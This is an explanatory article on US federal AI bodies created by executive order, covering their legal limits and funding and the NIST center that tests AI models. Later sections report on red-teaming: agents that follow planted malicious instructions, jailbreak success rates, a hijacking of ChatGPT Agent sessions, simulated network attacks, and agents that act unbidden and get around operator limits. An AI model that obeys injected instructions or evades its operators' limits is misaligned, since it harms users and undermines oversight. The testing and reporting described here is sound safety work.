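# US federal AI oversight and research bodies created by executive action

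## How a President creates an AI body by executive order

Most of the US federal bodies that test, coordinate or fund work on artificial intelligence (AI) began with a President's instruction to an existing department. Congress passed a broad statute on AI research and coordination in 2020, but by early December 2026 it had not created a regulator for AI models. Without one, Presidents of both parties have acted by executive order.

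An executive order is a signed, published directive from the President to the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue one, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer written for Congress. Courts and legislators accept the practice anyway. It goes back to George Washington, who asked his department heads for an account of their affairs. *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), by the advocacy group States United, counted 292 orders by Donald Trump between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, more than Barack Obama or George W. Bush signed in eight years.

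An executive order has legal force only when it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has already given the President. Otherwise, it reaches only the people who work for the President. An order backed by such a power can also reach private companies. In the Defense Production Act, for example, Congress let the President put defense-related contracts ahead of other business, and Trump relied on that act in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic.

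A President can have a new office open in the Commerce Department within weeks, but cannot create a commission like the Federal Trade Commission. The heads of the fifteen executive departments, such as Commerce, Energy and Justice, take office with the Senate's consent, but the President can dismiss them at will. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, set out its powers in a statute, gave its several members fixed terms, and allowed the President to remove them only for stated causes. Presidents have usually been careful about giving such commissions orders. Joe Biden's main AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, October 2023), left the independent regulatory agencies out of its definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to use their powers.

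### Drafting, authority and host agency

The procedure for drafting executive orders comes from one that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. A draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. OMB circulates it to the agencies with a stake in it, and three rounds of comments are common. Lawyers at the Justice Department then review its form and legality, the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors, and the President signs it. The idea for an order can come from the White House or from an agency that wants the whole executive branch to follow a policy but lacks the power to bind other agencies. Richards noted that Presidents have skipped these steps on important orders and that doing so has no legal consequences.

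Every order opens with a claim of authority. Biden's 2023 order cites "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws" without naming a particular law, and Trump used the same formula in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is usually enough to rearrange work inside the executive branch. A President who needs a specific statutory power tends to cite it. In a July 2025 order on AI exports, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* reprints in its notes, Trump cited section 301 of title 3, which lets a President hand his own statutory functions to other officials, and used it to let two officials appoint members to a group on economic diplomacy. In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), an order on civil-service posts, he cited four sections of the personnel laws.

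The opening line is only a rough guide, though. Biden's order opened with a generic formula, but in one section he used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. To learn whether an order binds anyone outside government, a reader has to look for the statute in the body of the text.

The President next chooses a host agency, the existing department or agency that will house the new body. This choice matters because an executive order cannot create legal powers, so the new body has to borrow its host's. A body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, joins an agency that writes voluntary technical standards and does not regulate. The Energy Department has supercomputers, so the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directed the Secretary of Energy to build and run a computing platform for science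 that uses the national laboratories' machines. The Justice Department has lawyers who can sue, and Trump's December 2025 order placed a task force there to challenge state AI laws in court.

The main text of an order then assigns tasks to named officials and sets deadlines. Trump's first AI order of his second term, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and gave OMB's director 60 days to revise two memoranda on agencies' use of AI. The export order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up a program. As that program shows, a new body can exist on paper with only a name, a responsible official, a list of what applicants must submit, and a deadline.

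### Staff and outside advisers

A new body's first employees usually come from elsewhere in government. A department head can reassign people within the department, and another agency can lend staff through an arrangement called a detail. Hiring from outside takes longer because most federal jobs are filled through a competitive process set by Congress. Congress has also let the President make exceptions to that process, and Trump cited this authority, among other powers, in the civil-service order. An exception can speed up recruitment or change the terms of employment, but salaries must still come from money Congress has appropriated.

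A President needs a statute to create a new Senate-confirmed director for an AI body. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, Congress establishes by law the offices that officers of the United States fill, apart from a few that the Constitution names. Without a new statute, a President can give an existing official a second title or put an employee in charge of a team.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a President or an agency sets up a group to get collective advice and at least one member is not a federal officer or employee. The agency must file a charter before the group meets, balance the membership among points of view, announce meetings in the Federal Register, normally open them to the public, and keep the group's papers available. A federal official has to call or approve each meeting. Unless a statute sets another term, the committee ends after two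 years if it is not renewed, so renewals are often issued in batches. The Federal Register (2025) for October 6, for example, lists an executive order on advisory committees under a heading for their establishment, renewal and termination. The committee can only advise, and someone with legal authority must still make the decision.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 does not apply to a council made up only of federal employees, so most White House AI councils have had no outside members. In the Homeland Security Act, Congress also let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt committees from the 1972 act. Biden used this exemption when he directed the Secretary to form an AI Safety and Security Board that included company executives.

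### Paying for a body that Congress has not funded

Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law by which Congress lets an agency spend. An executive order cannot replace an appropriation, so the practical question is how far a President can stretch appropriations that Congress passed for something else. Congress has long tried to limit this. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), the manual of Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the first attempt to 1842 and lists two later ones that still shape the law, the Tawney Amendment of 1909 and the Russell Amendment of 1944. The Tawney Amendment came after Theodore Roosevelt had appointed commissions without asking Congress, and the Russell Amendment came after Franklin Roosevelt had created wartime agencies by executive order.

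The Tawney rule is now in section 1346 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. Agencies may not use public money for the pay or expenses of a commission, council, board or similar group, or for the cost of staff on loan to it, unless the group is "authorized by law". The executive branch has long read that phrase broadly, so a general statutory power to do the work can be enough. AI councils depend on an exception in the same section, which lets an agency help fund an interagency group that works on matters of common interest if the agency has a representative on it. The representatives get no extra salary.

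Under Senator Richard Russell's rule, now section 1347, an agency that has existed for more than a year may not spend money on its expenses without a specific appropriation or authorization from Congress. If a President replaces the agency with another that has much the same duties, the old agency's time counts toward the new one's year. A different agency also may not pay for the same work on its behalf unless Congress has specifically allowed it.

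In addition to these permanent rules, Congress attaches a condition, called a rider, to its yearly spending bills. The rider bars agencies from jointly financing a board or similar group without "prior and specific statutory approval" for that arrangement. A body created by executive order therefore needs Congress's approval before several agencies can jointly fund it. In *Veterans Administration Funding of Federal Executive Boards* (1986), GAO, the federal audit office, agreed with the Veterans Administration that the rider covered the Federal Executive Boards, which coordinate federal offices in large cities. Congress later exempted those boards. Spending acts of the early 2020s also exempted projects of the National Science and Technology Council, a coordinating group that Bill Clinton created by executive order in 1993 and that houses the government's main committee on AI research.

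These rules largely explain the usual design. A free-standing AI agency would face the restriction in section 1347 within a year. A council of officials is cheap because each agency pays for its own representative and one of them typically supplies the secretariat. An office inside NIST or the Energy Department is safer still, because it is probably not a separate "agency" and the host can pay for it as long as the work fits the purposes for which Congress funded the host. However, such an office depends on the host's budget.

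Congress can also strengthen a body by funding it. In two cases that Richards cited, from 1937 and 1947, the Supreme Court treated appropriations acts as ratifying a President's earlier reorganization, because Congress had funded the new arrangement and shown that it knew about it. Congress can also withhold money, and the National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* lists this among the ways Congress has tried to restrain orders it dislikes.

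### What the closing clauses take away

Nearly every modern executive order ends with the same few provisions. The final section of Executive Order 14179, a typical example, begins by preserving whatever authority the law gives to a department or its head. If Congress assigned a decision to the Secretary of Commerce, an order creating a White House council does not transfer that decision to the council. The President's leverage over the Secretary is the power to dismiss them. The same passage protects OMB's role in budgets and proposed legislation, so a new body cannot bypass OMB to ask Congress for money.

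The President then instructs officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The first half means that officials must follow the statute if it conflicts with the order. It does not save an order whose plain purpose is unlawful. The government relied on similar wording to defend Trump's 2017 attempt to cut grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court refused to let a general saving phrase cancel the specific command that came before it. The second half means that officials do not have to act without money, so a secretary who has no funds for a testing laboratory does not disobey the President by failing to build one.

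Trump ended Executive Order 14318, on data center permits, by charging the cost of its publication to the Department of Energy.

Under the last clause, the order gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. If the Secretary of Commerce misses the 90-day deadline, only the President can insist on compliance, and no company, researcher or citizen can sue under the order to enforce it. The clause does not shield later agency actions, however. Courts do not review the President's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency decisions, but they do review the acts of agencies that carry out orders, so a developer fined by an agency could challenge the fine.

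### Where presidential power ends: the steel seizure case

The leading case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them producing. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered giving Presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but rejected the idea.

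Judges today rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who tied the President's power to what Congress had done. A President has the most authority when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized his action, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put Truman's seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

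Congress's silence sometimes supports a President's claim of authority. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld orders that withdrew public land from private claims without a specific statute, partly because Presidents had issued at least 252 orders reserving land and Congress had not objected. That argument is weaker for AI testing, because AI models belong to the companies that trained them and Presidents have no long history of ordering software companies to hold back products.

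So an office that tests models with their developers' consent raises no serious *Youngstown* problem. An order that forbade a developer to release a model would put the President close to Truman's position. The developer's lawyers could even argue that his power was at its "lowest ebb", because Congress chose persuasion over compulsion in 2020 when it gave NIST a role in AI built around voluntary standards. The government could answer that bills for mandatory testing are still pending, so Congress has not rejected it. That reply has some force, but it only gets the President into the "zone of twilight", where he would still need a constitutional power that covers the domestic release of a commercial product, and it is hard to see which one does. Invoking national security would not automatically settle the question. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a dispute over a ruling of the International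 Court of Justice, the Supreme Court denied legal effect to a presidential memorandum even in foreign affairs, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the President the power to issue it.

### A worked example: testing every frontier model

Suppose a President wants an office to test all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. On March 1, the President signs an order directing the Secretary of Commerce to open an Office of Model Testing inside NIST within 90 days.

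By that evening, the office has a name and a legal parent agency. The Secretary has until May 30 to carry out the instruction of a President who can dismiss him. He can appoint an acting director from NIST's staff, reassign a few NIST evaluators to the office, and borrow more from the Energy Department. Developers' legal obligations are the same as they were on February 28, but he can write to them and propose voluntary agreements to share a model before release. If some developers already have such agreements with NIST, testing could start that week.

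The Secretary can't expand the body without money for new staff, secure rooms, time on powerful computers, and contractors who know about biological weapons or computer intrusion. NIST can shift some funds between activities, but it generally has to notify the congressional appropriations committees of larger shifts. If the government is running on a stopgap bill that extends last year's budget, it usually can't start new activities at all. A proper budget would then come on October 1 at the earliest, when the fiscal year begins, and only if Congress agrees.

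Suppose five companies build frontier models and four sign. The fifth declines and announces a release for June. The office can ask again, or it can test the model after release, as any customer could, and publish what it finds. The President might direct agencies not to buy untested models, if procurement law allows. The Attorney General can enforce existing criminal statutes. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump issued on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order also deals with government review of cyber-capable models, but its instruction to the Attorney General does not cover a company that refuses a test.

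An executive order cannot require every AI company to hand over its model. That takes a statute, as do the powers to delay a model's release, fine a company that ignores the delay, and subpoena internal safety records. A statute could also give the office its own budget line and a Senate-confirmed director with some protection from dismissal. Without a statute, the next President can close the office on the first day of the term.

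### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers. He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

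The choice of term can confuse readers because "superintelligence" already had a meaning, as Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers use it for a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task, while the new official usage is broad enough to include a spam filter.

The order did not change existing law. It defines SI using the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress enacted in 2020, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new statutory definition for Congress to consider, a period that ended on November 28. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised its clients that existing statutes, regulations, contracts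 and grants keep their wording until someone with the authority to do so amends them. The firm expects the new term to spread through solicitations and guidance, and sees a risk that federal language will diverge from the "AI" of state laws and international standards. NIST has announced that it is updating its communications.

### The main bodies since 2018

Most of these arrangements rely on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress passed it as part of the annual defense bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over Trump's veto. The Act defines AI and gives NIST its mandate for voluntary AI standards. It also provides for a White House coordinating office, an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee and a temporary task force on research computing. None of the bodies it created has the authority to issue orders to developers.

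Trump created the newest body in the table, the Super Intelligence Force, by announcement in early October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. It has four members in all, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups, as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

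In the table, an asterisk marks a body based on the 2020 act, and a dagger marks one that a secretary or deputy secretary created without an order naming it.

| Body and starting year | Instrument | Host agency | Mandate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (2018) † | Deputy Secretary of Defense's memorandum | Defense Department | Speed up military use of AI | Became part of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022 |
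| Select Committee on AI (2018) * | White House charter; took on the interagency role under the 2020 act in 2021 | White House science office | Coordinate agencies' AI research | The act still provides for an interagency committee |
| National AI Initiative Office (2021) * | 2020 act | White House science office | Support and coordinate the federal AI research effort | Statutory basis in force |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force (2021) * | 2020 act | National Science Foundation and White House science office | Plan shared computing and data for researchers | Ended after its final report in 2023 |
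| National AI Advisory Committee (2022) * | 2020 act | Commerce Department | Advise the President and the Initiative Office | Statutory basis in force |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) † | Secretary of Commerce's decision | NIST | Test AI models and develop measurement methods | Active as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| White House AI Council (2023) | Executive Order 14110 | Executive Office of the President | Coordinate work under the order | Lost its basis when Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
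| Chief AI Officers Council (2023) | Executive Order 14110 | OMB | Coordinate agencies' own use of AI | OMB kept it in an April 2025 memorandum |
| AI Safety and Security Board (2024) | Executive Order 14110 | Homeland Security Department | Advise on AI in critical infrastructure | Lost the order behind it in January 2025 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot (2024) | Executive Order 14110 | National Science Foundation | Give researchers computing and data | The foundation continued it after the revocation |
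| AI Education Task Force (2025) | Executive Order 14277 | White House science office | Promote AI teaching in schools | Order in force |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | Executive Order 14363 | Energy Department | Build an AI platform for scientific research | Order in force |
| AI Litigation Task Force (2026) | Executive Order 14365 | Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws in court | Order in force |
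| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | President's announcement | Led by the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinate federal AI policy | Announced in October 2026 |

The Safety Institute is an exception because the Secretary of Commerce created it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary and NIST tasks on testing and guidelines but did not mention an institute. Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary, set it up two days later to do that work. When Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, the institute lost many of its assignments but stayed in NIST, since the order had not created it and a Secretary of Commerce could keep it open.

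## The Commerce Department center that tests AI models

Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe AI. NIST had to describe how developers should do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It also had to start developing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for capabilities that could do harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had to help it provide places to run the tests.

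Raimondo gave this work to a new US AI Safety Institute (AISI) rather than spreading it among NIST's existing laboratories, and in April 2024 she named five more of the institute's leaders. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* said that AISI existed "at the direction of President Biden". That may be why some later accounts, such as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, credit the order with founding it.

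### One center under three names

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised to free innovators from such standards. CAISI would nevertheless stay in NIST and continue the institute's work of signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for dangerous capabilities and writing guidelines.

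The Center took its third name after Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence". By mid-October it was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 description almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

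| Task | AISI (2023–2025) | CAISI (2025–2026) | CAISSI (since fall 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing US models | Capabilities that matter for national security | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Kept; the Center also becomes industry's main contact in government | Kept |
| Guidance | Guidelines on safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept |
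| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Civil society groups | A senior adviser leads contact with them | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Added: their capabilities, adoption, hidden back doors and foreign influence | Kept |
| Work abroad | Common approaches to testing and standards | Changed: resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards | Kept |

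A month after the first renaming, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policy steps for federal agencies. It directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, to evaluate national security risks with American developers, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare testing methods. It also directed NIST, including CAISI, to get AI failures included in the plans that companies and agencies already use for computer emergencies (cited in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan provided no funding or legal powers.

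In October 2026 the Center published ten voluntary practices for AI developers with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers cases in which an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself, does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's limits. The practices range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting the agent down and notifying the government, though no rule requires companies to take that last step.

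The Center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that agencies may buy through a federal platform called USAi. Purchasing gives the government some leverage that testing alone does not, but only over developers that want federal customers.

The Center dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, and its listed tasks no longer include work on authenticating AI-generated content. Its new tasks on foreign models probably changed its public output more than either removal did, because most of the evaluations it has published since then are of Chinese models.

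### What developers agree to

AISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's simultaneous agreement with the British government's testing institute.

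NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also says the Center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. Accounts differ on which partnerships these were. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described the three new signatories' agreements as "renegotiated", but a government spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). The spokesperson's account fits the announcement better because OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies with previously announced agreements.

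In 2025, Lutnick told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters most for weapons, because a government expert can't type a secret detail about a pathogen or a warhead into an ordinary commercial system to see whether the model already contains it.

The companies' arrangement with the Center is voluntary, and NIST described its purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". A developer does not need the Center's approval to release a model, and no federal law on AI testing stops it from releasing one before the testers finish or leaving a flaw unfixed after they report it. The 30-day government review of cyber-capable models under Trump's June 2026 order is separate.

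Companies still have reasons to sign. They get a single point of contact in Washington and free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons that a private company cannot lawfully know. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work. CAISI cannot stop a release, which makes it easier for the industry to support, so this praise is only weak evidence that its tests are demanding.

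### How a test works

The developer of an American frontier model usually trains the public version to refuse certain requests and runs separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A tester whose request is refused learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. NIST explained that, for this reason, developers "frequently" give the Center models with reduced or removed safeguards.

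The most detailed public account of the method is NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. To measure capabilities, the Center compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with their filters switched off. It left the trained refusals in place, so a determined attacker might get higher scores. To test safeguards, it switched the American models' filters back on to match what the public uses.

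The Center reached the American models through cloud services. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained system, and the Center ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. For tasks with many steps, testers connect the model to a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The Center uses Inspect, a testing program from the UK institute, and limits how much text each model may process on a task. Without this limit, a model could score higher just because someone paid for more attempts.

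Cybersecurity has the most developed tests. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Another benchmark, CTF-Archive, has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

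The published biology tests are more limited. The Center asks a model sensitive biology questions and records how often it answers and in how much detail, but does not score the answers' accuracy. The tests therefore measure a model's willingness to help, and a confident wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure just as a useful one would. The Center's mandate includes chemical weapons, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no separate test for them, and its chemistry questions come from general science exams. Some of the missing work may well be classified, since a public list of questions about weapons would itself be a hazard.

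A better measure of danger is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A researcher might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory plan. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the results depend on who the volunteers are. In November 2026 the Center published a draft on how to run them. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), sets a deadline of February 22, 2027 for comments.

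Specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the Center convenes. The developer gets the findings while it can still act on them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with the American and British testers, who had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

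That example shows a voluntary arrangement working about as well as it can. The company wanted to know about the flaw and fixed it with little effort, without being forced to. A finding that called for months of delay would be a harder test.

By May 2026 the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. It has published only a small share of these evaluations. The detailed findings about American models that do become public mostly appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests.

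### Published results

AISI and the UK institute published their first joint results in late 2024, from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI posted the o1 evaluation on December 18. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The institutes called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

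The next major evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, was more political. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Lutnick said in NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that "American AI dominates". The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

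In the security tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

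One objection to such comparisons is that the models are tested under different conditions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models had their developers' filters on during the safeguard tests, while the Chinese models ran on the Center's servers without any filters their developers might add to their own services. The Center acknowledged that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards, but pointed out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what an attacker could do with downloaded weights, but a much weaker guide to what a customer would encounter on DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own website.

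#### How the Center measures a model's lag

The Center's best-known number comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, 2026, which puts DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. To get there, the Center borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

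P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

The Center finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7 percent of the time. The Center then looked for an American model with a score similar to DeepSeek V4's and found GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time.

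DeepSeek's own tests suggested a much smaller lag. They put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The scores show where the disagreement comes from. On all five science and mathematics benchmarks, V4 came within six points of GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on three others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into practice systems | 71% | 46% | 32% |
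| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

These three count for a lot because the Center weighted five fields equally, and V4 was tested on only one benchmark in each of two fields, cyber and abstract reasoning. The Center built CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench itself, and it estimated V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks.

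The Center responds to a charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also kept some tasks private so that developers could not have trained on them, which is a reason public benchmarks tend to overstate models' abilities. This is a good defense of the choice of tests, but the weights are still a matter of judgment. Counting every benchmark equally could well have produced a shorter lag, so "about eight months" is best read as an estimate for a particular mix of skills.

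The same evaluation is evidence against the suspicion that the Center simply produces results to suit the Secretary. In 2025 the Center found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one. In this evaluation, it listed among its key findings that V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

Outside researchers have also raised concerns about what benchmark averages leave out. The Center asked for comments on a draft of its testing practices, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on the reliability of AI agents. A model that always solves the same half of its tasks gets the same average as one that solves every task half the time, but a company would trust them with different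 jobs. Scores published at different times may also not be comparable. When NIST (2025) published censorship scores for another Chinese model that December, it had enlarged the set of questions and warned readers not to compare the scores directly with DeepSeek's.

#### Attacking a simulated company

In July 2026 the Center and the UK institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to make its weights public. The timing was useful to defenders, who could learn about the model's cyber capabilities before anyone could download it.

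The main exercise was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

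The test network had no defenders, set off no alarms that mattered, and contained a path that its designers had put there for an attacker to find. The testers therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

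Scores can also vary between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint test and 21.4 percent in the Center's own assessment earlier that month. The gap between models is much larger than this difference, so the ranking holds, but small differences on these benchmarks deserve little weight.

These results appeared after the administration had reportedly told the Center in June to stop publishing assessments. The Center published another on September 17, rating Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then tested the model's safeguards and got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding is consistent with the Center's results for GLM-5.2, which never refused to help in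 ten tasks that involved building an attack.

### Staff and budget

Reports differ on the Center's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts it at about $15 million for the year and the British budget at almost six times that amount.

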